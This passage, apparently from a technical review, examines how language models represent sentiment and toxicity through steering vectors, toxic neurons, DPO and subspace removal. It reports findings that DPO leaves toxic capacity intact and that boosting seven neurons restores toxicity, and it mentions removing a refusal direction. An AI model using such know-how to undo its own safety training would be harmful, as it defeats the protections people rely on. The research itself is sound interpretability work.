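Each average in the study covers 132 contrasts, from 33 events written in four styles. The contrasts are not fully independent because the four versions of an event describe the same outcomes. If the remainders were identical across the four versions, there would effectively be only 33 contrasts. The measured cosines lie between the values the formula gives for 33 and 132 independent contrasts, even when it uses the share from each row of the table. This comparison is rough because the table gives medians across layers.

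A high cosine between averages is therefore weak evidence that individual contrasts resemble each other. Even if the share were only 5%, an average of 132 independent contrasts would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the shared direction. The share is more informative. At 20%, it is far above the 0.02% or so that a random direction would account for on average in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations. But it is far below the 99% in the invented example of restaurant and film reviews, and also below the 50% in the invented example of emotional support. The results from Du and colleagues show that sentiment contrasts can differ a great deal even when the texts describe the same events. Du and colleagues did not measure the share for emotional support or any other trait, so their results don't show whether sentiment is more uniform than other traits.

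### What the remainder contains

Some of the remainder is accidental, because two sentences with opposite outcomes use different words, and good service at a restaurant differs from good service on a train in more than sentiment. To test whether style also contributes, Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each contrast and averaged what was left for each tone and audience. They then assigned each contrast from a new event to the closest average. Accuracy was above a strict shuffled-label baseline by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 points for audience. The difference between good and bad therefore depends partly on style, although these figures don't measure how much of the remainder is due to it.

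In the erasure tests, the researchers removed the three dimensions that distinguished the four styles, separately for tone and audience. They removed three because four averages can differ from one another in at most three dimensions. The measures of style on new events fell to between 46% and 64% of their original values. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect, and removing dimensions computed from shuffled labels left 97% to 99%. The researchers edited saved activations, not a running model, so the tests show where information about style lies but not that the model uses it when it writes.

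Du and colleagues asked Llama for a sentence in one tone about an event with a good or bad outcome. During generation, they added a vector for another tone at layer 20, after removing the part of the vector that lay along the sentiment direction. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with four others: one generated without steering and three steered with a random vector, the vector for a wrong tone or the vector for the opposite tone. It rated the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs and chose the steered sentence in 93.6%. The outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 sentences. The weakest result was for a restrained tone, where the right vector beat the wrong one in only 22 of 32 comparisons.

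The experiment shows that tone can change without much effect on sentiment, but it does not test the remainder directly. The researchers averaged over good and bad outcomes to get the tone vectors, so each vector represents what a tone adds to any text. The remainder represents how the difference between good and bad changes from one tone to another, and anything a tone adds to both texts cancels out of that difference. A more direct test would compare a sentiment vector made only from formal texts with one made from texts in every style, to see which works better when the model is writing formally. If they worked equally well, the variation that Du and colleagues found would matter little for steering.

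The texts are also artificial and short, with at most 35 words each and no surrounding conversation. In one check on human writing, the casual-to-formal direction correctly ordered 18 of 20 sentence pairs, compared with about 10 for random directions. That check concerned tone, so it is still unknown how much sentiment contrasts vary in ordinary human writing.

### Valence and arousal

Several recent studies look for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used texts labelled with 27 emotions and took the difference of means between the texts for each emotion and neutral texts. In a Llama model, the direction along which these 27 vectors varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with valence at the best layer. No single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal, which is how calm or excited an emotion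 is, but a combination of several reached 0.87. With only 27 emotions to fit, a combination can match the scores well partly by chance.

Sun and colleagues ran a better test by applying the directions to new material. They compared the readings for 44,728 English words with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word can't supply. This somewhat supports the view that valence depends less on context than other emotional properties do, at least for isolated words. They also mention that a team at Anthropic found a similar arrangement of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

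Steering along the valence direction also changed arousal. When Sun and colleagues steered responses to neutral prompts, a classifier's valence rating moved up or down by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Arousal rose in both cases, by 0.49 points when they steered towards pleasant text and 0.22 towards unpleasant text. They point out that people also tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) argues that a simple contrast between positive and negative texts mixes valence with arousal, and builds its valence axis from the average activations for nine emotions instead. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) keeps the difference of means but removes ten principal components from it before steering.

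Models may represent positive and negative sentiment separately rather than as two ends of one scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) compared sentences about being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected, and receiving an email about it. In three small models, replacing the activations for the neutral sentence with those for the good news had the largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the model. For the bad news, the largest effect came 14% to 27% of the way through. If this is right, the best layer for making a text more positive may differ from the best layer for making it more negative.

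One reason for caution is that the score compares words such as "congratulations" with a "negative" list of mostly neutral words, including "okay", "noted" and "fine". Another is that the method section defines the peak as the layer with the maximum effect on the score. Bad news should lower the score, so unless the calculation ignored the sign, the peak for bad news would have been a layer where it had little effect.

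### What "one sentiment direction" means

The phrase accurately describes an average difference between positive and negative texts. This difference lies along a direction that recurs across new events, tones and audiences, and Pythia relied on such a direction to classify reviews. This does not mean that most of the difference between any two texts lies along that direction, or that a word always has the same value on it. The phrase also leaves open whether a model's state depends on how it learned something. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a related kind of valence in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*.

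Li and colleagues had models play a text-based maze game in which a wind carried them to a square that added or subtracted fifteen points. Sometimes the game announced this three moves in advance. They used a difference of means to find a direction for good and bad outcomes, then measured how often the reading was higher for a good outcome than for a bad one, where guessing would give 0.5. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, a direction computed when the game gave the result as a number scored 0.942 on such cases and 0.930 when the game gave the result in a sentence. A direction computed from announced outcomes scored 0.886 on announced outcomes but only 0.711 on unannounced ones, even though the game stated the result in both. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.830 on announced outcomes to 0.580 on unannounced ones. The direction therefore transferred well between wordings but much less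 well from announced to unannounced outcomes. The outcomes were points in a game, so this may not apply to the tone of a text, but a similar comparison would be possible with reviews or conversations.

Li and colleagues also show that steering along a direction can work even when the model hardly depends on it. Adding the direction to Qwen3-4B's activations changed 3.8% of its moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1% each. Removing it at the same layer barely reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. Removing similar directions at three layers reduced the difference by about 2%, and by 19% in a version that the researchers had trained on the maze. These effects are much smaller than the 76% loss in Pythia, but Tigges and colleagues removed their direction at every token and layer, a much larger change.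 Researchers need to remove a direction to measure how much the model normally relies on it, because successful steering shows only that the direction can influence the output.

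## Studies of how models represent toxicity

While sentiment researchers mostly looked for directions in a model's activations, toxicity researchers have also looked for the neurons that write such directions into the residual stream. Most of this work concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

### How a neuron promotes a word

An MLP layer has thousands of neurons. Each has an input vector, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its firing strength:

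firing strength = nonlinear function of (input vector · activation)

MLP output = sum over all neurons of (firing strength × output vector)

Both vectors stay the same after training, so only the firing strength changes from one text to the next. Llama and other newer models calculate the firing strength in a slightly more complicated way, but the second equation still holds. An output vector is therefore much like a steering vector built into the model, with a strength that depends on the input.

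The dot product of an output vector with a word's vector shows how strongly the output vector promotes or suppresses that word. Suppose the dot product is 2 for "idiot" and −1 for "friend". A firing strength of 0.5 then adds 1 to the score of "idiot" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "friend", which multiplies the odds of "idiot" over "friend" by about 4.5. This is only the direct effect, and later layers may also react to the added vector.

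Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this calculation to look for toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations, on 561,808 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe took as input the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens in a comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but if toxic comments are rare in the data, labelling every comment non-toxic would also give high accuracy.

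The probe's weights form a direction in activation space. The researchers collected the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed closest to this direction and identified the words they promoted. One neuron in layer 19 promoted swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Others promoted sexual terms.

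To test these vectors, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one from the last layer's activation while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially provocative openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe, and to 0.305 when they subtracted only the output vector of the layer-19 neuron. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. After "You are such a piece of", the model's most likely next word changed from a swearword to "work".

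A change at the last layer acts almost directly on the word scores, so subtracting a vector that promotes swearwords almost necessarily makes swearwords less likely. The experiment confirms that the researchers interpreted the vectors correctly, but it can't show how much of the model's ordinary toxic output comes from these neurons.

### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the model less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The researchers built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia openings. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other was its output when steered towards toxicity with PPLM. Training lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

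DPO barely changed the toxic output vectors. Like all the other weights in the model, they had a cosine above 0.99 with their earlier versions. The toxic neurons still fired less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the region where those neurons fire. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. When they multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458 with no rise in perplexity.

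Seven neurons are therefore enough to restore the toxicity, but this doesn't show that their weaker firing had reduced it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in four models and found it incomplete.

Their test is a form of activation patching. In the pre-DPO model, they fixed the firing strength of each neuron in a chosen set at its average in the DPO-trained model, and left all other weights unchanged. If weaker firing in toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, this change alone should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. They tested the 256 neurons closest to the probe, and a smaller set in which each neuron had at least one toxic word among the ten words it promoted most. They scored the output with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, so the scores are not directly comparable with the Perspective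 scores in the earlier study.

| Model | Top 256 as share of all MLP neurons | Share of DPO's reduction from top 256 | Neurons promoting toxic words | Share of DPO's reduction from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.26% | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06% | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.11% | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |

The second column is calculated from the layer sizes given in the paper. The paper's text gives the share of toxic neurons as less than 0.05%, which matches the smaller sets in the three newer models but not the sets of 256. In either case, toxic neurons have far more influence than their numbers would suggest, but they account for less than half of the reduction.

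Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less along the probe direction, and the remainder contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points with the probe or against it and whether its activation was positive or negative. For example, a neuron that points against the probe and has an activation of −0.10 adds a little toxicity, because the two negatives multiply to a positive. Moving its activation to −0.05 halves that contribution.

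Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 (to 0.139, against 0.210) and Mistral (0.138 against 0.191), and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. Patching keeps the changes that happened to help and drops those that hurt, which probably explains how it can beat DPO. The experiment is good evidence that the reduction is spread across many neurons, but weaker evidence that DPO acts on four distinct kinds of neuron, because every neuron that came to contribute less must belong to one of the four groups. The size of a neuron's change also had almost no correlation with its alignment to the probe.

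The shares in the table also depend on which other groups are patched. In Llama, patching the first group alone lowered toxicity by only 0.008. Adding the other three in turn lowered it by a further 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. These effects do not simply add up, so toxic neurons might matter more in combination with others than alone.

None of this rules out a single toxicity direction, since many neurons can each add a little along the same direction. A fixed vector could then work well even though no small set of neurons is responsible for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe from the last layer's activation, toxicity fell in all four models, and the reduction was 50% to 94% as large as DPO's. In Llama, however, perplexity more than doubled, as it also did after DPO.

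### One direction, several, or a list of swearwords

Toxicity is a broad label. The annotation rules in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) separate obscenity, insult, threat and identity attack (hostility towards people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion). A belittling political comment can count as toxic and insulting without containing a swearword, a threat or an attack on a protected group. If models represent these categories differently, a single steering vector may suppress swearing without reducing threats.

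The neuron studies found some signs of such a division. Both teams applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the 128 toxic output vectors in GPT-2 medium. In the later study, the first direction promoted strong swearwords, the second milder insults and the third sexual terms. But the method always returns perpendicular directions, so the fact that these are perpendicular does not show that the model itself separates these kinds of toxicity.

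Yang and colleagues also report that 74.7% of output vectors pointed with at least one of these three directions and against another. As they note, this makes it hard to sort neurons into toxic and anti-toxic. But chance alone would produce almost the same figure, since three independent coin tosses fail to all match 75% of the time. The figure is therefore no evidence that the model represents swearing and insults as opposed, or even as related.

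The idea of a toxic subspace, a set of directions taken together, is older than this work. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, reported that removing a low-dimensional subspace from a model's sentence representations left almost no toxic representations, and that the subspace generalized to several collections of toxic text. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, give a reason to remove a subspace rather than individual vectors. Silencing the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, while making toxic neurons fire ten times as strongly raised toxicity quickly. These neurons can therefore produce toxic text but are not necessary for it, because other neurons can add up to the same direction.

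Their method, GLOSS, also appears in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025). It runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the main directions among the differences in each MLP layer's output. It then scores every direction by how many of its top words appear on a list of bad words, keeps the high scorers from all layers and combines them into one subspace. Finally, it edits the weights so that the MLP layers it targets can no longer write into that subspace:

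new MLP output = old MLP output − its part within the toxic subspace

This is directional ablation with several directions, applied permanently and only to MLP output. The table gives average Detoxify scores for the first ten tokens written after the same 1,199 provocative openings. ProFS is an earlier method that removes a separate subspace at each layer.

| Model | Unmodified | GLOSS | ProFS | Random subspace |
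|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.317 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.296 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 0.227 | 0.473 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.414 |

Removing the toxic subspace cut toxicity scores by 43% to 54%, so the models do rely on it for much of their toxic output. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions hardly changed toxicity, which rules out general damage to the model as the cause. Removing the toxic subspace also degraded the models somewhat, raising Gemma's perplexity from 15.76 to 17.37 and lowering the similarity between Qwen3-14B's text and Wikipedia articles on the same subject from 0.486 to 0.378. Removing more dimensions reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity, so the extra directions encode some toxicity along with other information.

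Duan and colleagues also argue that the subspace is global, meaning that all layers share it, but the evidence for this is weaker. GLOSS beat ProFS clearly on two of the models in the table but only slightly on the other two. In another test, the researchers multiplied a toxic direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to average activations from early and late layers. The top words became swearwords, but if the addition is much larger than the original activation, the words it promotes will rank highest at any layer.

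Toxicity may also involve more than the MLP layers. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports that its location varies between models, layers and components. Editing MLP components lowered the share of text a classifier labeled toxic by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Editing attention components alone raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream avoids having to choose between MLP and attention components, because both write to that stream.

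*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports the clearest failure to find a direction for toxicity. It used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. When the researchers removed the difference-of-means direction, the model stopped refusing outright but still did not write toxic text. Removing a second direction, derived from a comparison of two models, made the output unintelligible. Attacks on groups may have no simple direction, but the test looked for more toxic text after the removal, so the results may reflect what makes a model refuse more than what makes it abusive.

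Most of the successful studies depend on swearwords at some stage. GLOSS ranks its directions with a list of bad words, although Duan and colleagues note that another measure of toxicity could replace it. Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much vocabulary alone can reduce toxicity. They averaged the word vectors of five swearwords and subtracted the average of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They then changed the firing strengths of 55% of the MLP neurons by 1% each, raising or lowering each one to reduce the output along this difference. Toxicity fell to between 0.239 and 0.318 in the four models. Using the probe trained on half a million labelled comments in the same way lowered it to between 0.125 and 0.241, so the ten words achieved most of the probe's reduction.

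The prompts in these experiments often lead to swearing, so the results provide little evidence about polite threats or contempt for a group expressed without profanity. A better test would compute a direction from each category of toxicity and check whether steering with it also reduces the others.

### Toxic features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one has a single recognisable meaning. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders to look for toxic features in two layers each of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a string of profane and derogatory words through each model, noted which features were most active and discarded irrelevant ones by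 hand, which left three to eight features per layer.

Goyal and colleagues then compared two ways of using these features. Setting them to zero wherever they were active lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtracting a fixed multiple of one feature's direction at every token had a much larger effect. In GPT-2, toxicity fell almost to zero at the highest strengths, but nearly all of the text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength with little loss of fluency. They suggest that Gemma's larger size or different autoencoder might explain this.

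As with sentiment, removing a direction shows better than steering how much a model relies on it. Setting a feature to zero removes only the activation the model produced, so the modest result suggests that these features account for a modest part of the model's toxicity. Subtraction can go much further, pushing an activation to values the model may never produce on its own.

The number of toxic features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Steering Gemma with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average with a dictionary of about 65,000 features than with one of 16,000. In the larger dictionary, toxicity was split into narrower features, each covering only part of it. Adding the toxic features' directions together reduced the difference to 0.01. One broad direction and several narrower ones can thus both be correct descriptions of toxicity.

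Goyal and colleagues also checked whether steering had erased the model's knowledge of toxic language. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions could still explain the history of a swearword or why slurs are harmful, although it sometimes garbled the words. They judged the answers by reading them, without a numerical score. They acknowledge that using profanity to choose features may miss toxicity that depends on context.

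### How toxicity compares with sentiment

None of these toxicity studies reports how much of an individual contrast lies along a shared direction, which Du and colleagues put at 17% to 30% for sentiment. It is therefore unknown whether toxicity is more uniform than sentiment. Separate measurements for profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks would be especially useful, because a high figure for toxicity as a whole might come mostly from swearing.

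The evidence that models use these directions is similar for sentiment and toxicity, but the results are not directly comparable. Removing one sentiment direction throughout Pythia eliminated 76% of its accuracy above chance, while GLOSS reduced toxicity by roughly half by removing a subspace of several directions. The first experiment measured how well a model classified reviews, and the second measured the toxicity of the text a model wrote. GLOSS also left attention layers able to write into the subspace.

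A clearer difference between the traits is that a sentiment direction is meaningful at both ends, while the word lists in Duan and colleagues' paper show no meaningful opposite for toxicity. When they reversed their toxicity probe and the toxic output vectors, the top words were mostly fragments and programming terms, such as "BorderStyle" for the probe and "assertFalse" for one of the output vectors, and none suggested politeness or kindness. The ten-word direction had a friendly end only because Yang and colleagues had chosen friendly words for it.

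This difference affects how far it makes sense to steer. Subtracting a positive sentiment vector can turn praise into criticism, which is still ordinary text. Subtracting a toxicity vector helps until the toxic part is gone, but subtracting more may push the model towards unrelated words. This could be one reason GPT-2 small became incoherent as its toxicity score approached zero.

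## Experiments that add one fixed vector to change sentiment or toxicity

The simplest way to test whether a direction in a model's activations can steer its text is to add the same vector on every input and score the output with a classifier. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Turner and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations for "Love" and "Hate".

### How Activation Addition is applied

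Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), adds the scaled difference between the two contrast prompts' activations to the activations at the start of the user's prompt, just before a chosen layer. The researchers pad the shorter contrast prompt with spaces and subtract token by token, so each position the contrast prompts cover gets its own vector and the other positions get none. Besides the layer and the strength, the method has a setting for where the addition begins, which they fixed at the first token. They found that adding the differences at later positions steered more strongly, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

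Adding a "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a strength of 5 changed how an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters continued "I hate you because", from "you are a liar" to "you are the best person in my life". Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" was ineffective. In one GPT-2-XL example, at layer 10 with a strength of 3, the model still continued with "you're a jerk".

The added vector can be much longer than the activation it is added to. For anger minus calm at a strength of 10, it was nearly ten times as long. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the resulting activation came from the vector, so the method nearly overwrites the first few tokens. A random vector of the same length also changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. Adding only the difference between the two prompts' embeddings at the same layer had little effect, so the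 method is not equivalent to inserting the word "anger".

For their printed GPT-2-XL examples, the researchers picked the most striking of three completions. Benchmarks with a thousand prompts are therefore better evidence.

### Results on reviews and web text

The method dates from 2023, but the benchmark results below come from a 2024 version of the paper. They cover two Meta models, the older OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). In the sentiment test, the models continued IMDb film reviews, and the SiEBERT classifier judged whether the continuation had the opposite sentiment to the review. In the toxicity test, they continued randomly chosen openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Perspective scored the continuations. Both tests used the love–hate pair. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the prompt and its continuation.

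| Test | Model | Success or toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | OPT | 0.445 → 0.564 | 9.4 → 21.0 | 0.423 → 0.363 |
| Negative to positive | Llama 3 | 0.417 → 0.669 | 6.1 → 15.2 | 0.426 → 0.275 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 0.175 → 0.432 | 9.0 → 24.2 | 0.430 → 0.387 |
| Positive to negative | Llama 3 | 0.138 → 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 | 0.437 → 0.354 |
| Toxicity | OPT | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | 0.369 → 0.329 |
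| Toxicity | Llama 3 | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 0.391 → 0.365 |

The vector changed sentiment far more than toxicity. On negative reviews, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points for OPT and 25 for Llama 3, but perplexity more than doubled in both models, and Llama 3's relevance fell by about a third. Some increase in perplexity and loss of relevance is unavoidable, because praise is an unlikely continuation of a complaint and resembles it less.

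Steering reduced toxicity by 16% in OPT but only 5% in Llama 3. The prompts were openings of random web texts, which lead to little toxic output even without steering, and unsteered Llama 3 was already almost as low in toxicity as steered OPT.

### Whether the method was state of the art

In the 2024 version, Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for detoxification and for making negative reviews positive. The main competitor was a decoding method by Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*. PREADD computes the next token's probabilities twice, once from the ordinary prompt and once with a prefix such as "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion." It then exaggerates or reverses the effect of the prefix:

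new score = ordinary log probability + multiplier × (log probability with prefix − ordinary log probability)

A multiplier of 2 doubles the effect of the positive prefix. For toxicity, the prefix describes abusive text, and a multiplier of −1 pushes the output away from such text.

On negative reviews, PREADD scored 0.624 with OPT, above ActAdd's 0.564 with the same model. ActAdd had the top score only because it reached 0.669 with Llama 3, a newer model on which PREADD had not been run. On positive reviews, two methods in Turner and colleagues' table did better than ActAdd, although they write that only one did. PREADD scored 0.631 and FUDGE, which adjusts token probabilities with a small classifier, scored 0.532, while ActAdd scored 0.432 with OPT.

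Turner and colleagues also argued that PREADD sacrificed fluency for its success, with a perplexity of 67.1 on negative reviews. However, they had copied PREADD's results from the original paper, which used different sampling settings. Pei and colleagues sampled from all possible tokens, while Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, which produces more predictable text. They also used different GPT-3 models to calculate perplexity. Unsteered OPT had a perplexity of 49.6 in Pei and colleagues' study and 9.4 in Turner and colleagues' study. PREADD raised perplexity by 35% over its own baseline, while ActAdd raised it by 123%.

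The success rates are also hard to compare because the baselines differ. Pei and colleagues reported that unsteered OPT turned 14.1% of negative reviews positive. Turner and colleagues measured 44.5% and could not reproduce the lower figure, even with the other team's sampling settings. The two teams used different classifiers, which may explain part of the gap. PREADD improved on its own baseline by 48 percentage points and ActAdd by 12, but PREADD's lower baseline left more room for improvement.

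Turner and colleagues later dropped the claim. The ICLR 2025 version, which co-author Gavin Leech has posted as *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), states that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA". It compares the methods on one model from the Llama 3 family, using a love-minus-hate vector at layer 6 with a strength of 3. It also adds a test from *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), in which a model replies to toxic messages from 4chan's /pol/ forum. That paper's method, model arithmetic, combines next-token probabilities from several models or prompts and can include a classifier.

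| Method | Toxicity, web openings | Toxicity, 4chan messages | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.323 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.265 | 0.246 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 0.305 | 0.395 | 0.349 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.302 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 0.234 | 0.420 | 0.339 |
| Model arithmetic with classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.471 | 0.459 |

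ActAdd clearly beat prompting on sentiment and roughly matched PREADD and FUDGE on three of the four tests, but it had the highest perplexity of any method on all four. It did worst on the 4chan test, where toxicity fell by 6%, compared with 37% for the best method, and perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0. This may be because changing only the first few tokens has less effect when a whole abusive message follows them, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

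### Mean-centring, and how the two traits overlap

ActAdd needs an opposite for each trait, which is awkward for toxicity because it has no obvious one. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, replace the opposite with ordinary text:

steering vector = average activation on target text − average activation on general text

The subtraction is necessary because a model's activations share a large offset from zero that has nothing to do with the target. Suppose activations average (10, 1) on general text and (10.5, 3) on loving text. Steering with the second average would mostly add the 10 common to all texts, whereas the difference, (0.5, 2), keeps what is distinctive about loving text. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that subtracting an opposite may also remove this offset, which could explain why "Hate" had to be subtracted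 from "Love".

They illustrated the problem with fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. In a late layer of GPT-2-XL, the uncentred averages for all three genres promoted the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

For toxicity, the researchers had GPT-2 Small continue the first halves of 95 toxic comments. They made one vector from 500 paragraphs of loving text written by GPT-3.5, and another from Jigsaw comments that scored zero for toxicity and every related category. For general text, they used a sample of web pages like those in GPT-2's training data. One classifier scored the continuations for positive sentiment and another for toxicity.

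The loving vector lowered toxicity and raised sentiment, and did better on both than ActAdd or an uncentred average of the same loving text. The non-toxic vector also lowered toxicity but did not raise sentiment much, so the two traits are at least partly separable.

However, none of the vectors raised sentiment without also changing toxicity. This may be due to what the words mean rather than how the model represents them. Loving text is almost never abusive, so a vector that produces it will lower toxicity even if the model represents sentiment and toxicity as unrelated directions. Text without abuse can be gloomy, cheerful or neutral, so removing abuse need not change sentiment much. ActAdd's love–hate vector also lowered toxicity, which fits this pattern.

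A more direct test would measure the angle between the two vectors and then remove their overlap:

remaining vector = loving vector − its part along the non-toxic vector

If the remaining vector still raised sentiment but no longer lowered toxicity, that would be good evidence that the model can change the traits separately. If the vector still lowered toxicity, the cause would probably be the loving content itself, or a part of toxicity that the non-toxic vector had missed.

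The contrast texts are also a weakness. Jigsaw comments differ from web pages in length and style as well as toxicity. Three of the five sample comments in the paper are praise, so the non-toxic set was not purely neutral. The loving paragraphs are mostly romantic verse addressed to "you", and the steered continuations reproduce that style. One repeats "forever" three times in a row, and another includes "I love you, and I love you too".

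Such text scores well on both classifiers without being a sensible reply. Jorgensen and colleagues chose the strengths that gave the lowest toxicity (65 for the loving vector, 80 for the non-toxic one and 5 for ActAdd) and did not measure fluency in this experiment. Many samples generated with all three vectors are incoherent. This could partly explain the lower toxicity, because a garbled sentence is less likely to contain a recognisable insult.

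### A classifier direction with a strength for each input

Both methods apply the same strength to every input, however toxic or negative it is. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generation with Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), which keeps the direction fixed but calculates the strength separately for each input. This is a simple form of conditional steering.

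The researchers first write about 100 pairs of prompts, such as a request for an insulting comment and a request for a polite one, and record the model's activations at each layer. They then train a logistic regression classifier to estimate the probability that an activation will lead to text with the trait:

score = classifier weights · activation + bias

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

The concept activation vector is the list of weights divided by its length. It points in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. To remove a trait, the researchers choose a low target probability, convert it to a score and calculate how far the activation has to move:

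strength = (target score − current score) / length of the weights

Suppose the weights have a length of 5 and the target probability is 5%, which corresponds to a score of −2.94. An activation with a score of 2 (a probability of 88%) needs a strength of −0.99, while one with a score of −1 (27%) needs only −0.39. An activation with a score of −4 (2%) is below the target, so GCAV does not change it. To add a trait, GCAV does the same calculation with a high target.

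Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of GCAV. GCAV-Input labels activations according to the prompt, while GCAV-Output keeps only prompts whose responses had or lacked the trait as intended. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2, with the 1,000 most toxic openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* and 1,000 negative IMDb reviews.

| Method | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, ordinary model | Positive continuations, chat model | Positive continuations, ordinary model |
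|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.181 | 0.415 | – | – |
| Prompting | 0.191 | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.478 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.455 |
| Model arithmetic | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.484 | 0.496 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.469 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 0.396 | 0.557 | 0.483 |

GCAV-Output cut the toxicity score by 51% in the chat model but by only 4% in the ordinary model, where GCAV-Input cut it by 16%. Model arithmetic appears to do much better in the ordinary model, but its perplexity was 174, and many of its outputs were short, irrelevant replies such as "What?" and "Me too", which can get a low toxicity score because they have almost no content. Zhang and colleagues reasonably excluded it from that comparison.

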